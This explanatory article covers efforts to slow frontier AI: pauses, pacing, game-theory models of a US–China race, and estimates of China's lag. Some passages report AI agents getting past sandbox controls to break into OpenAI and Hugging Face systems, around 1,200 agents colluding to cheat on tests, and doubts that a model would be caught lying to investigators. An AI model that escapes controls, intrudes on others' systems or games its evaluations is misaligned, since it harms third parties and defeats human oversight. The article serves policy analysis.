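# Slowing frontier AI under great-power rivalry: pauses, verification and commitments that can be reversed

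## What does it mean to slow AI, and who could do it?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building it. The list of models that qualify changes every few months. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Third Way, counted seven when it came out. In late 2026 the strongest models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. Slowing frontier AI means deliberately lengthening the time between one level of capability and the next. Supporters hope to use that time to make models safer and to let the public decide how to live with them. Opponents answer that delay holds back medical cures and economic growth, and that a rival country may not wait.

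### How developers build a frontier model

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers begin with random weights and run the model over an enormous body of text, code and images. At each step the model predicts the next piece, and the training software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This stage, called pretraining, uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the next stage, post-training, developers give the model tasks and reinforce the behaviour that scores well. The finished weights fit on ordinary storage drives, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

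The quality of an AI model depends on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power used to train the model, and engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the seconds they run. For example, a company that runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Rules about frontier models often start from compute because anyone with access to the records can calculate this total. Third Way calls compute a workable proxy for the frontier, but also wants definitions that follow capability.

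Algorithms are the methods of training. If researchers find a way to reach the same capability with half the operations, each chip does the work of two, so a fixed ceiling on FLOP permits stronger models as methods improve. Data is what a model learns from, and it increasingly includes text written by other models. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and it lets a follower catch up cheaply.

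Human researchers used to supply nearly all the ideas and code behind these inputs, but that has changed quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the autumn Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examine its internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to AI, according to the Associated Press story in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Fear that it will move too fast for humans to control drives most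 of the current interest in slowing down.

### Training, internal use and release

A company can hold a model back before training it, before using it in its own research, or before releasing it to the public. Delaying training makes the next model arrive later. A ban on internal use prevents the company from using a finished model to help build its successor. Delaying public release alone may barely slow progress, because the company can keep using the model internally.

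Anthropic gave an example of all three on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more, to guard the model's weights better and work on alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage. A sceptical newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, describes the other two measures: Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable, with safety and security work exempt, and it is withholding some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic kept selling its existing products, and had released new Claude models on 22 September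 and 9 November. A company can therefore slow one activity while continuing others at full speed, so reports of a "pause" need to specify which activity has stopped.

A company can also slow AI less visibly by reassigning staff. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley wrote that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

### Pause, pacing and staged release

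A pause stops the development of more capable models for a set time or until stated conditions are met. The best-known proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Its signers called on every AI lab to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the companies would not act quickly, but no leading developer paused.

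Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he says the problem was always what anyone would do with the extra months. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, and he compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models offer much more to study, and that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the danger. His objection applies more to alignment research than to the other things the 2023 signers wanted. Auditors, common protocols and ways to check compliance take years to build even when models are weak, and most of that work was still undone when companies began asking for it three years later.

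Pacing means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping progress. Amodei states that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take the time they need to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Pacing is less demanding for developers than a pause, and it avoids a compute overhang, the build-up of unused chips during a pause that could feed a burst of progress when the pause ends. It is also vaguer, because it requires an agreed measure of speed, whereas a ban on training above a certain size sets a clear threshold. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued on the podcast ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, but he still preferred pacing to a pause.

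In a staged release, the developer releases an existing model in stages, first to testers or a few chosen users, with a check before each expansion. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. Staged release limits who can misuse a new model and gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not stop the developer from training the next one.

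### Who controls what

A single company controls its own training schedule, internal use of models and release dates. It can also let outsiders monitor its work. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, inspectors from an outside body with continuing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But one company acting alone has little control over the frontier as a whole, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and another soon takes the place of one that waits.

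Several companies could agree to slow together, which would remove most of the disadvantage of slowing first. American competition law is an obstacle, because agreements among rivals to hold back their products are legally suspect. Lawyers already see demand for advice on such agreements, and Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, trace the new phase of discussion about them to Amodei's September essay. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

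A government can change the law for every company on its territory at once. It can require tests before release, forbid training above a threshold, grant exemptions from competition law or withdraw export licences. Washington has so far preferred lighter measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models up to 30 days before release, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The article also warns about heavier measures, because each unpredictable interruption of American models pushes customers towards cheaper Chinese alternatives. Amodei has asked Congress for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier lab.

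Governments can control chips more easily than other inputs to AI, because so few firms can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, using extreme-ultraviolet machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration to restrict which chips and machines China can buy. Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they use at least as much electricity as a town. Control weakens once a chip has left the factory, and China is working to replace foreign suppliers with its own. Algorithms and weights are much harder to control. A researcher can carry a better training method abroad in memory, and a thief can copy weights without anyone noticing.

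In practice, the governments of the United States and China could together cover almost all frontier development. Each can bind the developers on its own soil but not the other's, and there is no higher authority to which either could appeal. Global coordination is the last of the three steps in Amodei's plan, to be attempted "to the extent this is possible". Its urgency depends partly on the size of the American lead over Chinese models, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months.

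### How slowing became a live question in 2026

For three years after the 2023 letter, calls to slow AI came mostly from campaigners. Axios traces how this changed over the spring and summer of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and the Trump administration began to act as a gatekeeper for new models. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing.

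In July OpenAI had an accident while testing how well several of its models could hack. Some safeguards were switched off, and the models were supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models, working as agents (software that carries out tasks on its own), got past the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. No human had directed them to do so. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data. In response to the incident, it locked away the weights of the model chiefly responsible and delayed some of its frontier training. OpenAI had never planned to release that model, which was a research system, so a rule that applied only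 to public release would not have covered it.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff and leaders of the main AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing alone. They asked the American government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The site soon listed 1,171 signers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 on 2 August.

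Most of the signers came from two companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, shows that 533 of 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. About a quarter signed anonymously. The list is strong evidence of alarm inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but weaker evidence about the industry. The four largest groups of signers all work for American firms.

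The request was also narrower than much of the commentary suggested. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi stressed that the signers wanted the means to slow AI prepared in advance and had not called for an immediate slowdown, so people who thought it was too early to slow down could also sign. OpenAI and Anthropic responded in similar terms. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI's belief that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future", while Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement as showing a need for tools to do so.

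On 26 August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, made the July incident look worse. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that around 1,200 agents had cooperated to cheat on their tests, and that some had given up their own chance of success for the good of what they called the swarm. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the episode felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the incidents of six months before. Lambert was much calmer on ChinaTalk, arguing that strange behaviour should surprise nobody when a thousand copies of a persistent model are run without its guard layers and told to hack. Those instructions explain the hacking but not the choice of victims,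 since nobody had set the agents a task that involved Hugging Face's servers.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the inquiry's terms, limited it to one week of an episode that had lasted about two months, and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices. American law did not require the company to report the incident. The investigators also had to rely on one of the models involved to read through the records, and Mother Jones reports that they were not confident they would have caught it lying.

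Outsiders know still less about Anthropic's training delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The best external evidence is that Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its filing to sell shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to resume, so it could end the delay openly without breaking any rule. Both problems are harder between Washington and Beijing, because each government has secrets to protect and neither can take the other to court. Any plan for slowing AI together therefore has to address both whether a breach can be detected and whether a promise can be kept when the party that made it is free to drop it openly.

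## When does fear of a rival rule out slowing down?

Checking compliance and keeping promises matter only if both governments would rather slow down together than race. Advocates of full speed often deny that they would, arguing that a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so no agreement could last. Advocates of a halt reply that racing makes sense only if a country expects its rival to race. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, can state both positions exactly.

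### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt or a coordination game.

Changing one number can turn one game into the other. The table shows what a country gains from each combination of choices, using the values with which Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, illustrate the trust dilemma. (Their printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, which contradicts their own text.)

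| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 (trust dilemma) or 12 (prisoner's dilemma) | 1 |

If the rival races, racing is better in both games, because it brings 1 and holding back brings 0. The dispute about AI is therefore over whether a country that knew its rival had stopped would still want to race. If racing alone brings 12, it would, and the only stable outcome is for both to race. If racing alone brings 2, mutual restraint is also stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it. Game theorists call this kind of stable outcome a Nash equilibrium.

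A trust dilemma can still end in a race if the two sides doubt each other. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better once p exceeds one ninth, or about 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman infer that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still support a deal, but this depends on their belief that the benefit of avoiding a race is enormous.

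### Why racing might be best whatever the rival does

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. He argued that a government that understands superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) well enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent. Any deal would be unstable, because each side could quickly abandon it and race ahead, and would expect the other to try. In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash argued that a country can build nuclear bombs without using them and deter its enemies by threatening to retaliate, but that building a dangerous superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country that held back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with. On this reasoning, stopping makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*,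 a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, reproduces both arguments to answer them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the contrast between a nuclear first strike and the AI race algebraically. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it fails, and I the cost of trying. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, so the more damage a failed strike would do, the bigger the prize must be. In the AI race, D drops out of the corresponding threshold. A country that waits does not make catastrophe less likely, because its rival goes ahead anyway, so the expected damage is the same whether it races or waits. If that is right, governments could agree completely about the danger and still race. But the result assumes that one side's restraint has no effect on the other's, which an agreement is meant to change.

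Assuming that governments care mainly about relative power can also produce a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so time spent on safety always reduces security if the rival keeps going. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match humans at most tasks.) The paper justifies this formula by arguing that strategic defeat would be immediate, whereas loss of control lies in the future. Officials may think this way in a crisis, but the formula has no term for a disaster that hits both countries, so it cannot show whether fear of such a disaster would stop either one.

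### Why winning might not be worth it

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want to race: the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. They argue that a country could still lose what it wants to protect, even if it wins the race. An AI able to defeat a nuclear power would also threaten its maker's survival if the maker lost control of it. A rival that expected such an AI might attack data centres or chip factories before it was built. Even if the maker kept control, the few people in command of the AI would have enough power to override courts and elections.

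Katzke and Futerman also show how fear of a rival can still lead a state to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, they will build, because stopping doubles their chance of the worst outcome. Restraint becomes rational once they can reduce the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent.

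The chance that China builds advanced AI depends partly on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that the usual case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than supporters expect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to if Americans become convinced that it is. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that the behaviour of people who say they are racing does not prove that going fast serves their own interests.

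### How bad would a disaster have to be?

These arguments depend heavily on how people weigh doom against victory. In the philosophy teacher's model, a country that builds alone wins unless its AI escapes control, and nothing changes if nobody builds. Let q be the chance of doom, and suppose doom is r times as bad as winning is good. Holding back is then better than building alone when q is greater than 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 50 per cent, Ash's figure, if doom is only as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a country deciding whether to cheat on a rival that has stopped is in no danger of losing.

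Readers of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* questioned the value of r. One commenter noted that a leader might see superintelligence as a way to avoid ageing and death, which would make winning far more attractive. No survey or experiment can settle the value of r for a head of government, so the formula clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

Similar assumptions explain the results of the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Its teams differ in capability and choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, the highest score wins, and a winner with safety level s causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and the model does not allow a disaster to be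 worse than that.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader sets its safety level just low enough to make overtaking unattractive. That level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2, giving an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level and cuts the risk to 60 per cent. Teams' knowledge of each other's progress can also increase the risk. For two bitter rivals whose capabilities range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if both know everything. Inspectors who revealed how close a rival was to winning might therefore increase the danger, even if they also proved that the rival was keeping an agreement.

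*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from disaster, which can be any size. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game when it is smaller. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, accelerating alone is worth an extra 24 before subtracting c, so the countries race if c is below 24.

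In this model, the best reply to an accelerating rival is always to accelerate too, because both countries face the full risk as soon as one of them speeds up, and a second racer adds nothing to it. In reality two careless projects are probably more dangerous than one, and the paper lists this among the model's limitations.

### A map of four outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, added something the RAND model lacks, a gap between a leader and a laggard. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. Five quantities determine what is rational:

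- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's advantage.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, in units of a safe win. It can exceed 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, reflects how unpredictable the route to superintelligence is. When σ is close to zero, even a tiny lead guarantees victory.
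- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. A safety level of 0.85 means a racing winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure draws on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

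If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state that races against a pausing rival gains the equivalent of 1 − s, or 0.15, in capability. If the two are level and σ is 0.1, the racer wins 82 per cent of the time. The appendix derives four thresholds using B = (1 − s)/σ. The two right-hand columns apply them to a winner-takes-all race with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

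| Choice | Rational when C is at least | Level race (Δ = 0) | Leader ahead (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | 1.59 | −0.38 |
| Leader pauses even if the laggard races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 | 8.86 | 1.35 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| Laggard pauses even if the leader races | sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 | 8.86 | 16.38 |

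In the level race, if C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. This outcome is called Preemption, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of it. With C at 1, for example, racing against a pausing rival is worth about 0.57, compared with 0.50 for pausing too. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome is Trust, where mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, both states pause even without trust, an outcome called Safe Harmony.

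With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice and 62 per cent if it pauses while the laggard races, so it needs much less fear to pause. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. When fear is below about 1.35, both race. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls Subversion. Above 3.56, both pause.

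Trust no longer matters in this second case because, according to the formulas, it drops out once the lead exceeds about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that a racer gains by neglecting safety. A clear leader does not need to trust the laggard, but the laggard must fear catastrophe more than twice as much as in a level race before it joins the pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds a similar pattern with an independent model. In that model, only unsafe development is stable if the maximum risk of disaster is below 51.5 per cent, only safe development is stable if it is above 92.1 per cent, and both are stable in between. These thresholds are high because a racer loses only its winnings in a disaster. The experiment's main finding fits Subversion, because in both the side that falls behind is the one tempted to cut corners.

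Roussel and colleagues also found that pausing becomes easier when victory matters less or is harder to predict. If W falls to 0.7 in a level race, the Trust range runs from about 0.8 to 5.9. If W stays at 1 and σ doubles to 0.2, the range runs from about 0.8 to 2.2, and above that both states pause without needing any assurance. But confidence that superintelligence is within reach encourages a race.

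### What a "pause" leaves out

A state that pauses in this model continues to develop AI with maximum safety, and one side still wins. The leader therefore loses little by pausing, since it expects to win 88 per cent of the time anyway. Suppose instead that both states halted and nobody built superintelligence, that each valued this outcome at 0.5, midway between a safe win and a safe loss, and that a state racing alone was certain to finish first. Both states would then prefer racing to halting whenever C was below about 2.3. The leader would need a higher C to accept a halt than it needs to accept a pause in the model, and the laggard would need a lower one. But a halt would also keep the laggard in second place. If it valued that position at only 0.3, its threshold would rise to about 3.7.

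The model also ties danger to speed, so doubling the risk of catastrophe from racing, from 15 to 30 per cent, would also double the gain in capability. In a level race, Trust would then extend from about 0.6 to 21. Greater danger makes a trusted pause attractive sooner, but makes pausing against a racing rival very hard to justify.

C is the danger a government perceives, and the model assumes that both governments perceive the same C. If one government puts C at 5 and the other at 1 in a level race, the less worried government races whatever the other does, and the more worried one then does better by racing too. The more worried government would need a C of almost 9 to hold back. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising. They cite opinion polls, open letters, President Biden's 2023 executive order, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed the same year, and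 the founding of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it reveals little about how Chinese leaders see the danger. Polls showing that people are worried also do not establish how they would weigh catastrophe against defeat.

The states also choose only once, so neither can promise to pause and later change its mind. That leaves out the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer fails because neither can bind itself to keep it. Models that include time give mixed results. Abraham and colleagues let countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and found that cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose racing alone is worth 24, as in the earlier example, and the shared cost is 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, caution must be worth about 1.6 more per round than racing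 alone for a country that fixes its pace in advance to stay cautious. If the chance is 50 per cent, caution must be worth 14 more. Countries can also threaten to race forever after the first breach, but the threat works only if they can detect the breach.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a one-off game between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Repeating the game made competition worse, and cooperation became possible only when the model included existential risks that accumulate over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, with a risk of disaster whenever the leading AI gets ahead of safety research. Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour slowing down. But racing can remain stable even when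 safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, so progress in safety research alone does not guarantee that firms will slow down.

### Is pausing ever rational?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, takes the danger of AI seriously but makes the most sweeping case against a pause. Its author argues that rivals normally cooperate because they expect to be punished later for cheating. But the first country to reach a certain level of AI could end the contest for good and escape punishment, and secret research could look exactly like harmless work until it crossed that level. Since nobody can calculate the chance that a rival is cheating, the author recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the gap between the result a country gets and the best it could have had. The worst regret from pausing is permanent subordination to a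 rival, while the worst from racing is being caught and suffering sanctions or military strikes, which the author treats as a limited loss.

The argument about punishment applies mainly to the prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a country has no reason to cheat on a rival that is holding back, so it does not need the threat of punishment to keep the deal. The regret calculation also leaves out the possibility that a cheating country builds an AI it cannot control. If extinction is worse than subordination, the worst regret from racing can exceed the worst regret from pausing, and the rule can favor restraint. The author concedes in a footnote that even the limited-loss assumption can be challenged if the punishment for cheating is nuclear war.

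A commenter on the post added that the risk of losing control may fall as researchers learn more, so a country that cheats early would also harm itself by giving up the better odds that waiting would bring. The commenter also suggested that governments could make cheating visible by forgoing the most advanced chip factories and giant data centres. The author replied that better algorithms could break the link between compute and capability, and that the developers still willing to cheat during a pause would be the most reckless ones. The author also doubts that anyone could measure whether AI was becoming safer during a pause. If that doubt is right, two governments could stop together for years and still disagree about whether it was safe to start again.

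## Can the leading country slow down alone?

A country that is ahead may be able to slow down without anyone's agreement. In the Subversion case, the leader pauses while the laggard races, and the leader can still finish first if its advantage is large enough. Amodei wrote in his September essay that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. How long the United States could slow down depends on the size of that lead and on how fast China would advance without American models to learn from.

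### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose China is seven months behind and keeps its present speed whatever the United States does. If American developers stop, their lead lasts seven months. If they work at half speed, they lose half a month of lead every month, so the lead lasts fourteen months. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

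This calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who may at times go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. On this view, if American progress slows, Chinese progress will slow too. The leader therefore needs to know both the present gap and the gap that would open if China had to work everything out for itself.

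In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that China was about 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American lead. The first figure rests mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research institute, which found an average gap of seven months. The second comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which based its estimate on compute. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and on past trends that should produce a lead of about 13 months. Using evidence such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, the IFP estimated that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch found.

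The evidence behind the distillation figure is thin, as ChinaTalk's article concedes, and other estimates vary widely. Saif Khan told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has also written for the IFP, so his estimate is not independent support. The value of extra compute is also uncertain. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so the IFP's numbers imply that each doubling is worth a little over three months and a tenfold advantage about eleven months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the value of a tenfold advantage at one to two years.

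### How large is the lead?

On Epoch's score, which combines many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and up to the end of 2025 Chinese models lagged by four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, measures the capability of AI models with a method used in school examinations. It assumes that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). It estimates every θ and δ from the test results, then compares a Chinese model with American models of similar capability. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged American models by about eight months.

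DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months, because the company reported different tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44 and 78. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models more widely were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Training towards public tests, even unwittingly, makes the lead look smaller than it is.

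The lead also differs by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that Chinese model, released in June, to an American one from the previous December, but to one from February on hacking tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar lag in hacking, with the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The lead will also look smaller just after a Chinese release than just after an American one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, the month of its release, and ninth by September.

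All these figures measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was where the laggard is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will take to reach today's frontier. A government deciding how long it can slow down needs a forecast of the forward-looking gap. ChinaTalk's article also adjusts the gap by about two months in America's favour, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

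### How a follower keeps up

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is the best-documented way to follow a leading developer. American developers teach their newest models largely by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. According to the Hindustan Times, they now use more than half their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can collect the resulting answers and skip much of the trial and error. In one experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

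Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to catch up. Inventing better methods probably favours the leader, which can run more experiments. Copying the leader's methods helps, but the leader can copy too. Distillation helps the follower most, and Epoch AI guesses that it cuts a tenfold disadvantage severalfold without closing it. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, is more sceptical, arguing in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows. If so, cutting off distillation would set China back by less than six and a half months, and an American slowdown would use up the lead sooner.

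Followers have other methods too. ChinaTalk's article uses the word "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. A developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice environments far more cheaply and adopt techniques that others have already tested. Spies can also steal research secrets or model weights.

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to block distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through proxies abroad. The files a coding model edits and the tests it runs also reveal much of its method, even if its reasoning stays hidden. This makes coding the hardest skill to protect from distillation,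 and it may also be the most important one to protect, because it matters most for automating AI research.

Chinese developers and scholars dispute parts of this account. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report relayed in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason is that copying Claude can keep closing the gap but will hardly allow anyone to surpass it.

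### Why plans to slow come with export controls

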